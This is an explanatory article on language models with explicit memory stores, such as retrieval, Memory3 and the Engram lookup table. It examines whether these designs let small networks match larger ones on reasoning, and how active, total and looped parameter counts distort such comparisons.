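# Can small language models with explicit memory match larger models on reasoning, and what does parameter count hide?

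## What is explicit memory in a language model?

Explicit memory in a language model is a store of information, separate from the network that does the computing, which the network reads from as it works. Ordinary language models have no such store. Whatever they retain from training, from the date of a battle to the method of long division, is held in one large set of learned numbers, and for years developers made models retain more by making that set bigger. Since the early 2020s, several research groups have reported that a small network with a store attached can match the scores of a network many times its size. Most of the dispute over these reports is about what the scores measure and what counts toward a model's size.

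### How the network computes

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, each layer has two main parts. Attention carries information from one token to another. It computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector, compares each token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, and adds up their values, giving the most weight to the tokens whose keys match best. The feed-forward block processes each token separately, multiplying its vector by large matrices with a simple nonlinear step in between. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and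 runs the model again.

The entries of those matrices are the model's parameters, also known as weights. Pretraining sets them by running the network over billions or trillions of tokens of text and repeatedly adjusting the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This lowers the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct next token. A network that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69; at one quarter the loss would be 1.39. FLOPs count the arithmetic operations in training or use, roughly two (a multiplication and an addition) for each parameter that takes part in computing a token.

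Many large models leave most of their parameters unused for any given token. A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward block in a layer with many parallel ones, the experts, and a small gate sends each token to only a few of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight experts per layer and runs two of them per token. It has 47 billion parameters in total, of which 13 billion are active, meaning that they take part in computing one token. If the shared parts have s billion parameters and each expert, summed over the layers, has e billion, then s + 8e = 47 and s + 2e = 13, so e is about 5.7 and s about 1.7. Newer models use a smaller share of their parameters per token. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a network with 128 experts in each such layer, six of which run per token, giving 31.75 billion total parameters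 and 3.31 billion active ones. This saves computation but not storage, because all the experts must still be held in the machine's memory, as *Tying the Loop* (2026) points out.

### Why researchers want to separate facts from skills

This design does not store facts separately from skills. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) reviews earlier research that links factual associations mostly to feed-forward blocks in the lower and middle layers, and some arithmetic and multi-step work to the upper layers, but it describes this specialisation as partial. Training writes facts and skills into the same matrices, which is called entanglement. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (Wei, Cao et al., 2026) argues that this is a practical problem because adding room for facts requires enlarging the whole network.

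*KARLA* (2026) cites theoretical and experimental work that puts a network's capacity at about two bits of fact per parameter, with uneven recall of rarely mentioned people and things. At that rate, a model with seven billion parameters could hold at most 14 billion bits, a little under two gigabytes. Retrieving these facts is also inefficient. *Memory3* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that producing one token needs no more than about 10,000 bits of knowledge, while a ten-billion-parameter model uses all its parameters, which hold at least a billion bits, for every token. By that estimate, the model needs at most about one part in 100,000 of the knowledge it processes. The estimate is rough and assumes a tenth of a bit per parameter, a twentieth of the capacity above, but a higher density would make the needed share even smaller.

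Both arguments bear on reasoning only through a further idea, that facts crowd out skills. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small network learned to add large numbers from clean data, but scored zero when the training data also contained random numbers, until the experimenters made the network 1,500 times larger. If trivia generally has this effect on arithmetic, storing it elsewhere should give a small network better skills as well as better recall. Wang and colleagues offer some indirect support. Across 16 open models of roughly two to thirty billion parameters and 24 tests, knowledge scores rose with size more reliably than reasoning scores did, and some of the small models reasoned competitively. But the larger models also differ in training data and design, and Wang and colleagues claim no causal effect of size.

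Separation also makes a model easier to correct. Fixing a wrong entry in a database takes one edit, whereas fixing a wrong fact in the weights may take retraining, with side effects on other facts. It is less clear how cleanly facts can be extracted from a trained network. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that removing small sets of parameters can damage one fact in one format, such as answering a question, while leaving the same fact largely intact in another, such as judging a statement true or false. A fact may therefore not be stored in a single place. Most designs avoid the problem by adding a store to a network, or by training the two together from an early stage, rather than extracting facts from the finished weights.

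### The kinds of store

Surveys define explicit memory differently. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a memory explicit when it has its own interface for storing or retrieving, and implicit when it is a by-product of ordinary computation, like the keys and values that attention keeps for the current text. Its table lists mixtures of experts as explicit memory, but they fall outside the narrower definition of a store separate from the computing network, because experts do the computing themselves. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) requires memory to involve decisions about what to store, when to update it and how to delete it, which excludes a one-off search through a fixed collection. Such a search does count for the question of what a small network can gain from a store, and it is the oldest of the widely used designs.

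In retrieval-augmented generation, the memory is a store of plain text. An operator splits a collection such as Wikipedia into passages and computes a search vector for each one in advance. When a user asks where Napoleon was born, for example, search software finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's vector and places them in front of the question. The network then reads them through attention like any other text. Adding text to the store takes little computation, but the network has to process each retrieved passage from scratch. RETRO (2022) also uses a text store, but it retrieves new passages after every 64 tokens and feeds them into the network through additional attention layers.

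A database that the model queries stores facts more compactly. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, extracted 54.6 million entries from Wikipedia text before training, each pairing an entity and a relation with a value, such as (Napoleon, birthplace, Ajaccio). To look up a fact, the model generates a special token and a query, software appends the matching value to the text, and the model continues generating. Training excludes the returned values from the loss, so the model learns to look facts up and gets little reward for memorising them. *Co-LMLM* (2026) replaces the written query with a vector, so the database can also hold facts that do not fit the entity-relation-value form.

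Other designs store the network's own internal states. The kNN language model of 2020 stores the internal vector at each position in a large text collection, paired with the token that came next. For each new token, software finds the stored vectors nearest to the current one and blends the tokens that followed them into the prediction. If the collection contains several sentences about Napoleon's birthplace, "Ajaccio" becomes more likely after "Napoleon was born in". Memory3 instead stores attention keys and values, which the network reads directly.

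A learned lookup table is trained during pretraining, like ordinary weights, and stays fixed afterwards. The best-known example is Engram, built by Cheng, Tian and colleagues at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek and described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026). Engram uses the last few tokens, for instance the pieces of the name "Napoleon Bonaparte", to determine which rows of the table to fetch, without searching or reading retrieved text. A gate then controls how much of the fetched vector enters the network's computation.

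The store can also be a second neural network. Wei and colleagues pretrain a memory network to imitate the predictions of a kNN retriever. It then processes the same text in parallel with the main network, which stays frozen, and the final prediction is a weighted average of the two networks' predictions. The memory network may therefore give Ajaccio a high probability when the main network is unsure. In *MeMo*, by Quek, Lee and colleagues, a large frozen model sends questions in natural language to a smaller model trained on a particular collection of documents, then uses the replies.

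Latent slots differ from all of these in when the network writes to them. They are vectors that the network fills while it processes a text or solves a problem, and reads back later. They serve as working memory, and typically hold intermediate results for the current problem, such as a half-finished sum, rather than facts such as Napoleon's birthplace. Most models use the context window, the stretch of text that attention can reach, for this purpose. Zhoubian and colleagues list LM2 (2025), a model with dedicated memory slots, and the related Titans (2025), which keeps adjusting some of its parameters during use.

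### Memory3, an early worked case

Memory3 (Yang and colleagues) both explains what a memory store should hold and measures what its own store added. The paper distinguishes specific knowledge, where a recognisable input leads to a nearly fixed output ("China" and "capital" give "Beijing"), from abstract knowledge, such as the procedure for multiplying two numbers. Yang and colleagues argue informally that all specific knowledge can move out of the weights, because a network can reproduce it from an example text. They think examples could conceivably replace some abstract knowledge, but they don't claim that all of it can move. On this account, the store mainly holds facts, and any gain in reasoning would have to come from how the network uses the freed capacity.

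The best place to keep a fact depends on how often the model will use it. Writing a fact into the weights takes a lot of computation but using it from there takes little, while plain text takes little to store and a lot to use. Yang and colleagues calculate that, for their network, keeping a fact as stored internal states takes the least computation if the fact is expected to be used between about 0.5 and 13,400 times over the model's life. Common expressions therefore belong in the weights, expertise in stored internal states, and trivia in plain text.

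The store is built from 110 million chunks of text, each up to 128 tokens long, from encyclopedias, academic books, news and code. Before use, the network processes each chunk once and saves the resulting attention keys and values. Saving all of them would take about 7.2 petabytes. Yang and colleagues keep them for only the first 22 of the 44 layers, and for only eight tokens of each chunk in each attention head (one of several parallel units within an attention layer). Numerical compression then reduces the store to about four terabytes. In use, each stretch of 64 tokens is used to search for a new set of five chunks, whose saved keys and values are added to those of the current text in the attention step.

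Training the network to use the store was difficult. Supplying memories from the start of training did not help a smaller network, perhaps because an untrained network produces useless memories and attention learns to ignore them. The 2.4-billion-parameter model therefore went through ordinary pretraining on 3.1 trillion tokens, then a second stage with memories. In that second stage, the loss diverged after 120 billion of a planned four trillion tokens.

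With the store attached, the average over seven tests rose from 60.80 to 63.31. Yang and colleagues convert this gain into an equivalent size by comparing it with Llama 2, a model family from Meta, which gained 4.91 points when it doubled from about 6.5 to 13 billion parameters. By that measure, the memory is worth about half a doubling. The gains varied widely between tests. HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a short passage, rose by 7.4 points, which was over two fifths of the total gain. GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, rose from 51.33 to 52.84. The score without the store comes from switching off the memory in a network trained with it, so it may understate what the same network would have scored if trained without one.

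How well Memory3, the small network with explicit memory, performs relative to other models depends on which ones it is compared with. It beat Falcon-40B, which is 17 times its size and averaged 55.75. It lost to Llama 3 8B, which is about three times its size, averaged 65.77 and scored 75.82 on GSM8K. Phi-2, which has 2.5 billion parameters and no explicit memory, also beat Memory3 on GSM8K, with a score of 54.81. Researchers still compare new designs with older and weakly trained models, which makes the new designs look better.

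### Tests of knowledge, tests of reasoning, and chance

Wang and colleagues distinguish retrieving knowledge from reasoning by how much the stored information must be transformed to produce the answer. Retrieval means recalling a fact with little or no change, while reasoning means deriving something by inference, calculation, comparison or tracking a changing state. Most tests need some of each, so the labels in the table show which ability a test tends to rely on more.

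| Test | Contents | Main demand | Score from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | trivia questions with open answers | knowledge | about 0% |
| PopQA | questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure | knowledge | about 0% |
| GSM8K | grade-school arithmetic word problems | reasoning | about 0% |
| MATH | competition mathematics | reasoning | about 0% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | a mixture of logic, language and tracking puzzles | reasoning | varies by task |
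| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects, four options | both | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | a harder version, up to ten options | both | about 10% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science questions, four options | both | 25% |

Researchers differ on how to classify tests that require both knowledge and reasoning. Wei and colleagues count GPQA as a knowledge-intensive test. Wang and colleagues put its hardest subset, GPQA-Diamond, in the reasoning group along with MMLU-Pro, though they acknowledge that both require substantial domain knowledge. Cheng and colleagues treat MMLU-Pro as a test of knowledge. The same gain can therefore be reported as better recall in one paper and better reasoning in another, and readers can tell which it was only from the individual test scores.

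A test that seems to require only reasoning may also reward recall. *SynthWorlds* (2025) measures this effect by asking matching questions about two collections of documents that have the same structure of connections, one with real names and the other with invented ones. The reasoning is equally hard in both, so any advantage with real names comes from what the models memorised during training. Models did better with real names, and giving them access to the documents reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

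On a multiple-choice test with k options, a blind guesser scores 1/k on average, so a score of 28% is three points above chance on GPQA (25%) and 18 points above chance on MMLU-Pro (10%). The formula (s − c)/(1 − c), where s is the score and c the chance level, puts scores on a common scale. A score of 40% becomes 0.20 on GPQA and 0.33 on MMLU-Pro. Scores on small tests are also noisy. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a guesser's score has a standard error of about three points and will fall between 19% and 31% about 95% of the time. If a small model moves from 26% to 29% on such a test after acquiring a memory, the gain could be chance and doesn't show that the memory helped.

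A model can score well above chance without working out the answers. Wang and colleagues removed the correct option from questions in a science test and made "none of the above" the right choice. Accuracy fell sharply across the models they tried, but changed little when they added "none of the above" as an extra wrong option. The models had relied partly on recognising the right answer among the options, which is closer to recall than to reasoning, and which a store of facts could well improve.

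### Two versions of the claim

Reports that a small model with memory "matches" a much larger one conflate two claims. The strong claim is that the small network and its memory store score as well as a far larger network on hard reasoning, meaning problems whose difficulty lies in the steps even when all the necessary facts are at hand. The weak claim is that, for a fixed total number of parameters, a model scores better when some of them are in a store than when all of them are in the network. Wei and colleagues argue for a version of the weak claim, calling separately scaled memory a more "parameter efficient path" to better performance.

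The weak version can be true even if the strong one is false. If extra parameters mostly add knowledge, a memory store can replace many of them on TriviaQA but very few on MATH. An experiment that changes only the memory, while holding size, computation and training data equal, can establish the weak version. The strong version requires comparing models of very different sizes on reasoning tests that neither can pass by recall, and counting every parameter in both.

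## How many parameters does a model with memory have?

A model with memory has several correct parameter counts, and for some models the highest is fifteen times the lowest. The lowest covers only the active parameters, while the highest covers every learned number in the files that users download. Judging how fast a model will run requires a different count from judging whether it fairly beat a larger one.

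### Counting Qwen4-35B-A3B

The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B in early December 2026. The name gives 35 billion parameters for the main model and 3 billion active ones, meaning those used for each token. The main model is a mixture of experts that runs eight of its 256 experts for each token, plus a shared expert that always runs. oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026), a Japanese summary of the release, puts the active count at about 3.8 billion, so the name understates the arithmetic per token by about a fifth.

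The name Qwen4-35B-A3B also omits a lookup table that works much like Engram. Kellogg (2026), in *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B*, puts the table at 20.5 billion parameters and a separate drafting module at two billion. The drafting module guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks the guesses together, which can speed up generation but should not improve the answers. The total is 35 + 20.5 + 2 = 57.5 billion, close to the 57 billion that Qwen, Alibaba's model-building team, lists on the model's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The same site lists 56 billion for *Qwen4-35B-A3B-GGUF*, a copy that the company Unsloth converted to another file format.

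| Count | Parameters | What it includes | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | about 3.8 billion | the parts that run for one token | arithmetic per token |
| Main model | 35 billion | all experts, whether they run or not | fast memory needed |
| Main model and table | 55.5 billion | also the lookup table | how much the model could have learned |
| Whole release | about 57.5 billion | also the drafting module | size of the download |

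Developers don't have to use one of these counts in a model's name. Alibaba's earlier Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a main model of 125 billion parameters, six billion of them active, and a lookup table of 51 billion. Raschka's catalogue of model designs, *LLM Architecture Gallery*, lists it as 125B-A6B, which leaves out the table. vLLM's guide to running the model on its software, *Qwen3.8 Flash Next*, adds the table to the 125 billion in one sentence and includes it in the 125 billion in another. The file size shows that the table is additional. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 335 GiB, or about 360 billion bytes, which makes 180 billion parameters. If the 125 billion included the table, the file would be only about 233 GiB.

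### What the lookup table costs to read

Suppose the model has just read "New York City". The software takes the last two tokens ("York City") and the last three ("New York City") and puts each group through eight hash functions, which are fixed formulas that turn an input into a row number. Two unrelated phrases will sometimes get the same row from one formula, but they are very unlikely to share all eight. Each token therefore needs 2 × 8 = 16 rows. Kellogg gives the length of a row as 128 numbers, and the rest is multiplication:

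- 16 rows × 128 numbers = 2,048 numbers per token
- 2,048 numbers × 2 bytes = 4,096 bytes, or 4 KiB, per token
- 20.5 billion numbers × 2 bytes = 41 GB for the whole table

The table has about 160 million rows, and the model reads sixteen of them per token, or one ten-millionth of the table. The main model's 3.8 billion active parameters take up 7.6 GB at the same precision, nearly two million times as much data as those sixteen rows. Counting the rows as active would add 2,048 parameters to the 3.8 billion. A table ten times the size would still need only 4 KiB per token, so a developer can enlarge it without changing the active count.

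Because each token needs so little of the table, the table can stay in a computer's ordinary memory or on an SSD (the drive where a computer keeps its files) while the main model occupies the graphics card's fast memory. InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* tested the model on home computers, using a version that stores the parameters in about four bits each, which shrinks the table to a separate file of 11.52 GB. On a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, the model produced 126.6 tokens per second with the table in ordinary memory and 123.5 with the table on the SSD. The SSD lowered the speed of reading a long prompt more, by 22%, because the model then needs thousands of sets of rows each second.

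Most experts are also inactive for any given token, but they are much harder to move out of fast memory. When the tester put all the experts in ordinary memory, the speed fell from 126.6 to 41.6 tokens per second. The machine has to multiply the experts' matrices, whereas it only has to read the table. Cheng and colleagues add that the software cannot know in advance which experts it will need, because the gate that selects them depends on the network's intermediate results. The rows of a lookup table depend only on the tokens, so the software can fetch them while earlier layers are still running. In their tests, keeping a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory slowed the model by less than 3%.

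Using a parameter in the table thus takes much less computing than using one in an expert, which is a reasonable argument for leaving the table out of the name. The name can still surprise a buyer, because Alibaba's older Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is also labeled "35B-A3B" but has no such table. At the same compression setting, the older model is a 22.13 GB download, against 35.18 GB for Qwen4, and InsiderLLM measured it at 173.2 tokens per second on the same card. The two models also differ in other parts of their design, so the table alone may not account for Qwen4's slower speed.

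### Equal active counts, unequal models

Quoting only the active parameter count makes a mixture of experts look much smaller than it is. As part of their work on Engram, Cheng and colleagues trained two 30-layer models, each with 3.8 billion active parameters, on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. One is dense, with a single feed-forward block in each layer that runs for every token, and has 4.1 billion parameters in total. The other is a mixture of experts with 26.7 billion. Each of its layers has two shared experts that always run and 72 others, from which the gate picks six per token. The models do about the same arithmetic for each token, but the mixture of experts stores 6.5 times as many parameters.

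The dense model scored 35.5 on GSM8K and 15.2 on MATH, while the mixture of experts scored 58.4 and 28.3. The loss on held-out text fell from 1.768 to 1.634, so the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 17% to about 20%. TriviaQA scores also improved, from 33.0 to 48.8, but the gain on GSM8K was larger, so the additional parameters did more than store facts. Longer training could narrow or widen these gaps, since the 262 billion training tokens are less than a tenth of what Memory3 was trained on in its first stage.

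The experiment matters for any claim about a small model with memory, because many such models are mixtures of experts. By active parameter count, Qwen4 is in the same class as dense models with about four billion parameters. It would not be surprising if Qwen4 beat them, because its main model stores nine times as many parameters, not counting the table.

Even the dense model has slightly more total than active parameters, because it has a lookup table too. This vocabulary table has one row for each possible token, which supplies that token's starting vector. With about 128,000 tokens and vectors of 2,560 numbers, the table holds about 0.33 billion parameters, and a token uses one row of it. Cheng and colleagues leave the table out of their active count, which explains the gap between 4.1 and 3.8 billion. In their formal definitions, they also exclude it from the total, along with the final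 matrix that converts vectors into probabilities. These conventions hardly affect the count for a large model, but they can change it substantially for a network of a few hundred million parameters with a large vocabulary.

### Layers that run more than once

A lookup table adds stored parameters and almost no arithmetic, whereas looping adds arithmetic and no stored parameters because the network runs some of its layers repeatedly for the same token. Inkling 2 Mini, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in November 2026, stores 24 layers and runs the middle twelve three times, so each token passes through 12 + 3 × 12 = 48 layers. The company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) says that looping allows more reasoning per token and leads to correct answers in fewer tokens.

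Looping leaves the total at 26 billion parameters but makes the active count ambiguous. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) gives about three billion active parameters. *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, gives 5.4 billion if the looped layers are counted three times and 3.1 billion if each parameter is counted once. If a is the number of parameters, in billions, that run once per token and b is the number that run three times, then a + b = 3.1 and a + 3b = 5.4, so b is 1.15 and a is 1.95. The loop therefore contains a little over a third of the parameters that a token uses.

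Both counts are correct. The machine reads 3.1 billion different numbers from the stored model for each token, and 5.4 billion measures how much arithmetic it does with them. Estimating the model's speed from its stored layers, or assuming that a 24-layer model can do only 24 sequential processing steps, will produce an error of up to a factor of two.

Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen3.8 27B, a dense model from Alibaba, both scored 20 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Depending on how size is measured, the two models are either the same size or one is nearly nine times as large as the other.

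| Measure | Inkling 2 Mini | Qwen3.8 27B | Qwen3.8 27B relative to Inkling 2 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored parameters | 26 billion | 27 billion | 1.0 times |
| Active, counting each parameter once | 3.1 billion | 27 billion | 8.7 times |
| Active, counting repeats | 5.4 billion | 27 billion | 5.0 times |
| Output tokens per task | 152,000 | 110,000 | 0.7 times |
| Time per task | 9.0 minutes | 38.2 minutes | 4.2 times |
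| Cost per task | $0.59 | $3.53 | 6.0 times |

A headline could defensibly say either that a "3B model" matched a "27B model" or that two models of the same size scored the same. The number of operations needed for a whole answer is roughly 2 × active parameters (counting repeats) × tokens. Inkling 2 Mini wrote 38% more tokens, which cancels part of its advantage per token. Artificial Analysis puts the remaining saving in operations at about 2.8 times. The averages in the table give about 3.6 times, so the Artificial Analysis calculation presumably includes something that they leave out.

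### Memories without a parameter count

A text database has no learned parameters, so expressing its size in parameters requires a conversion rate. At two bytes per parameter, one gigabyte of text takes up as much storage as half a billion parameters. But if a network can hold about two bits of fact per parameter, as one estimate suggests, it would need four billion parameters to hold the same eight billion bits. Both rates are crude because text is repetitive and much of it states no facts, so a gigabyte of text contains far less than a gigabyte of knowledge.

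Reporting size in bytes avoids having to choose a rate for converting stored data into parameters, and it can change how small a system looks. At two bytes each, the 2.4 billion parameters of Memory3 take up 4.8 GB, while its memory store takes up four terabytes, more than 800 times as much. The parameter count therefore leaves out almost all the storage the full system needs.

A plain-text store also adds computation when the model answers a question. Five retrieved passages of 200 tokens each give the network 1,000 more tokens to process before it can start its answer. For a model with four billion active parameters, that takes about 2 × 4 billion × 1,000 = 8 trillion operations, as much as generating 1,000 tokens. The search vectors commonly come from a separate network, and leaving its parameters out of the count understates the system's size, though often not by much.

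A second network is easier to count because it consists of parameters. When it runs on every token, as Wei and colleagues' memory network does, its parameters belong in both the total and the active count. A seven-billion-parameter base model with a one-billion-parameter memory network should therefore be compared with a plain model of eight billion parameters. MeMo's memory model runs only when the main model queries it. All its parameters still belong in the total, but the amount of computation depends on how often the main model queries it and how long the replies are. No single active count describes such a system, so the number of operations per complete answer is a better measure.

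### Ways to match two models

Researchers who want to credit a gain to memory must choose what to hold equal between the models they compare. The usual choices are total parameters, active parameters, training FLOPs, training loss, storage, latency and cost per answer. A memory changes how these relate, so models matched on one generally differ on others.

Comparing models with the same total number of parameters isolates how well each design uses them. Cheng and colleagues removed 17 of the 72 selectable experts in their mixture-of-experts model and used the freed parameters for a 5.7-billion-parameter Engram table, keeping the total at 26.7 billion. They found modest gains on most tests. This comparison counts a parameter the same whether it sits in expensive fast memory or on an SSD, and it does not count repeated use, so a looped model can look equal to an ordinary one even if it does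 twice the arithmetic.

Comparing models with equal active parameters holds the arithmetic per token equal, which isolates the value of parameters that add no arithmetic. But total parameters can still differ by any amount, as they do between the dense model and the mixture of experts. Cheng and colleagues also trained a version of Engram with a table of 18.5 billion parameters. This version has 39.5 billion parameters in total and the same 3.8 billion active as their other models. A gain over the 26.7-billion-parameter mixture could therefore come from the design of the memory or from having 48% more parameters. Testing the design itself requires a comparison that matches both total and active parameters.

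Training FLOPs measure the computation used to train a model. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to run the network forward and four to work out the adjustments to its parameters. With 3.8 billion active parameters and 262 billion tokens, each model that Cheng and colleagues trained at this scale took about 6 × 10²¹ operations. Matching training FLOPs stops a design from winning merely because it trained for longer or had a bigger network to train. Cheng and colleagues excluded SCONE (2025), a rival design with large tables for short phrases, because it includes an additional network whose training would have given it more FLOPs than the other models.

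Models trained with equal FLOPs may not use them equally well. One developer can train a large network on few tokens and another a small network on many, and FLOPs don't measure the quality of the text. A large table may also need more training than the network around it, because a row changes only when a phrase that leads to it appears. The larger Engram table did not beat the smaller one on every test, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to insufficient training. They note that the larger table's advantage in loss was still growing when training ended.

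Models can also be compared at equal training loss. Two designs with the same loss predict ordinary text equally well on average, so any difference in their scores must come from something not visible in the average. Cheng and colleagues took an Engram model after 46,000 training steps, when its loss had reached the 1.63 that the mixture of experts reached after 50,000, and gave both models the same further training on long texts. The Engram model was better at finding scattered pieces of information in a long document. An Engram model from step 41,000, with 82% of the computation and a slightly worse loss of 1.66, remained competitive.

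However, matching loss cancels part of the memory's benefit. If a table mainly helps by lowering the loss sooner, stopping training early to equalise the loss removes that benefit. Loss is also hard to compare between developers because it depends on the test text and on how each model divides text into tokens. A model with longer tokens will tend to have a higher loss per token even when it predicts the same document equally well.

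Storage is the natural rule for someone with a particular machine, and it puts a text database and a network on the same scale, in bytes. Models with the same parameter count can need very different amounts of storage. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide to running the model on personal computers, lists compressed versions that store each parameter with between one and eight bits. Their weights need between 9.8 GB and 40.5 GB with the table left on the SSD, and heavy compression usually reduces accuracy. At eight bits the full download, including the table, is 62.3 GB. A comparison at equal storage therefore has to state the number of bits and which kind of memory it counts, since storage on an SSD costs far less than the same amount of memory on a graphics card.

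Latency, the time a user waits, includes time that FLOPs don't count, such as searching a database or moving data between kinds of memory. But it also depends on the machine and the software, not just the model. On a cheaper graphics card with 12 GB of memory, InsiderLLM got 33.7 tokens per second from Qwen4, about a quarter of the speed on the larger card. In rougher trials on that machine, which had 32 GB of ordinary memory, the model ran faster with the table on the SSD than in ordinary memory, the opposite of the result on the larger card. A badly chosen setting can affect speed more than the model does. Forcing the table onto the larger graphics card cut the speed from 138.8 tokens per second to 2.25 in a version with about one bit per parameter for the main model.

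Cost per answer depends on both the number of tokens a model writes and the price of each token. This matters because a model can make up for a small network by reasoning at greater length. Users can also change the cost without changing any parameters. Qwen4, for example, has four settings for how much it reasons before answering. But cost is an unreliable measure of computation, because prices also reflect a company's margins and discounts. The figure of $0.59 per task for Inkling 2 Mini is based on its maker's own price list. Artificial Analysis also reports that GPT-6 Luna, a closed model from OpenAI, scored 28 on the same index for $0.15 per task. That is a better result than Inkling 2 Mini's at about a quarter of the cost, but the price doesn't show whether the network is smaller, more efficient or simply sold for less. Still, latency and cost per answer are the only two of the seven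 measures that outsiders can observe directly for a closed model.

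## Does memory improve reasoning when size and computation are held equal?

In the best-known controlled experiment, memory raised scores by two to five points on tests that rely mostly on reasoning. Cheng and colleagues got this result in January 2026 by moving about a quarter of a model's inactive parameters from its experts to the Engram lookup table. When Alibaba's Qwen team made almost the same exchange, the loss fell slightly, but no type of test showed a clear gain (*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, 2026). The results may differ because the Qwen team trained its models for longer relative to their size.

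### How Engram looks up a phrase

A tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, assigns different numbers to "Great", "great" and "great" with a space in front. Engram first replaces each token's number with a shared one that ignores capitals, accents and spaces. This shrinks a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens by 23%, so more spellings of a phrase lead to the same stored information. It can also merge words with different meanings, such as "Polish" and "polish". The main network still receives the original tokens.

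A table with one row for every phrase would be too large, because 99,000 shared numbers make almost ten billion pairs and about a quadrillion triples. Engram therefore uses hashing, as Qwen4's table does, to pick eight rows for the last two tokens ("the great") and eight for the last three ("alexander the great"). It joins the sixteen rows into one vector, m, of 1,280 numbers. This vector depends only on the last three tokens, so it is the same in a history of Macedon as in a review of a restaurant called Alexander the Great.

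A gate then makes the lookup depend on context. Two learned matrices turn m into a key k and a value v, each as long as the hidden state h, which is the network's current vector for the token. The gate compares k with h:

α = σ( norm(h) · norm(k) / √d )

Here d is the length of the hidden state, 2,560 in the larger Engram models. The function norm rescales a vector so that its squared entries average one, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) maps any number to between 0 and 1. A vector rescaled this way has length √d, so the dot product equals d times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Leaving aside any learned scale factors, the formula reduces to α = σ(√d × cosine). Since √2,560 is about 51, a small positive cosine is enough to open the gate. A cosine of 0.05 gives α = 0.93, and a cosine of −0.05 gives 0.07. Attention in the earlier layers has mixed the preceding text into h, so the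 gate can be open for a phrase in one document and nearly closed for the same phrase in another.

Finally, the network multiplies v by α, adds a small correction computed from the gated vectors at this position and three, six and nine tokens back, and adds the result to h before the layer's usual attention and experts run. The larger models do this in layers 2 and 15 of 30. They carry each token's hidden state in four parallel streams with a gate for each, so a token gets eight gate values. Cheng and colleagues published pictures of gates opening at the ends of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". They chose the gates whose activity matched such phrases most closely and noted that some of the others had no readable pattern, so the pictures illustrate the mechanism more than they prove it.

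To find out which steps matter, they trained variants of a smaller network, a mixture of experts with three billion parameters. Adding a table of 1.6 billion parameters and reading it once, in layer 2, lowered the loss from 1.808 to 1.770. Reading it in layers 2 and 6 lowered the loss to 1.768. A single lookup in a deeper layer helped less. The loss rose most when they removed the gate, the separate gates for the four streams, or the merging of spellings. Removing the correction from earlier positions barely changed it. Including four-token phrases raised the loss slightly at that table size.

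Other groups have since tested or modified Engram. *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026) describes training tables inside one model, freezing them, and attaching them to a second model with a different tokenizer. The second model improved when it looked up phrases but hardly at all when it looked up single tokens, so the tables seem to hold information about phrases. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) introduces a variant, CoSE, that predicted text better than Engram at every table size tried on a small model. Engram is therefore unlikely to be the best possible table, but DeepSeek has used it in a released model. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reads Engram tables in layers 2 and 15.

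### Dividing a fixed budget between experts and a table

Idle experts and unread table rows need no arithmetic, so a developer can swap one for the other without changing the total number of parameters or the computation per token. Cheng and colleagues looked for the best split, where ρ is the share of inactive parameters in the experts and 1 − ρ is the share in the table.

They trained a series of models at each of two sizes and changed only ρ. The smaller models had 5.7 billion parameters, 0.57 billion of them active, and the larger ones had 9.9 billion, 0.99 billion of them active. The larger models therefore had about 8.9 billion inactive parameters to divide between the experts and the table. At ρ = 1 all of these were in the 99 experts, and at ρ = 0.8 about 1.8 billion were in the table.

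The loss curve was U-shaped. For the larger models, the loss was 1.7248 with experts alone, fell to its lowest value of 1.7109 near ρ = 0.8, and then rose again. At ρ = 0.4, with 43 experts left, it was about as high as it had been without a table. The curve for the smaller models had the same shape, and the best share for the table was 20 to 25% at both sizes. Cheng and colleagues attribute the higher loss without a table to the network having to rebuild fixed phrases by computing, and the higher loss with too few experts to a lack of capacity for anything that depends on context.

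A fall of 0.0139 in loss is small. It raises the typical probability of the correct next token from 17.8% to 18.1%.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, found a similar curve in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*. Their table is simpler, with no gate, and its rows go straight into the token's starting vector. They compared each model with a table to a mixture of experts of the same total size, training both on 300 billion tokens. When the network had few experts, adding more lowered the loss further than adding a table did. The table did better only after the number of experts had passed a "sweet spot", and it did worse again once it made up more than about half of all parameters.

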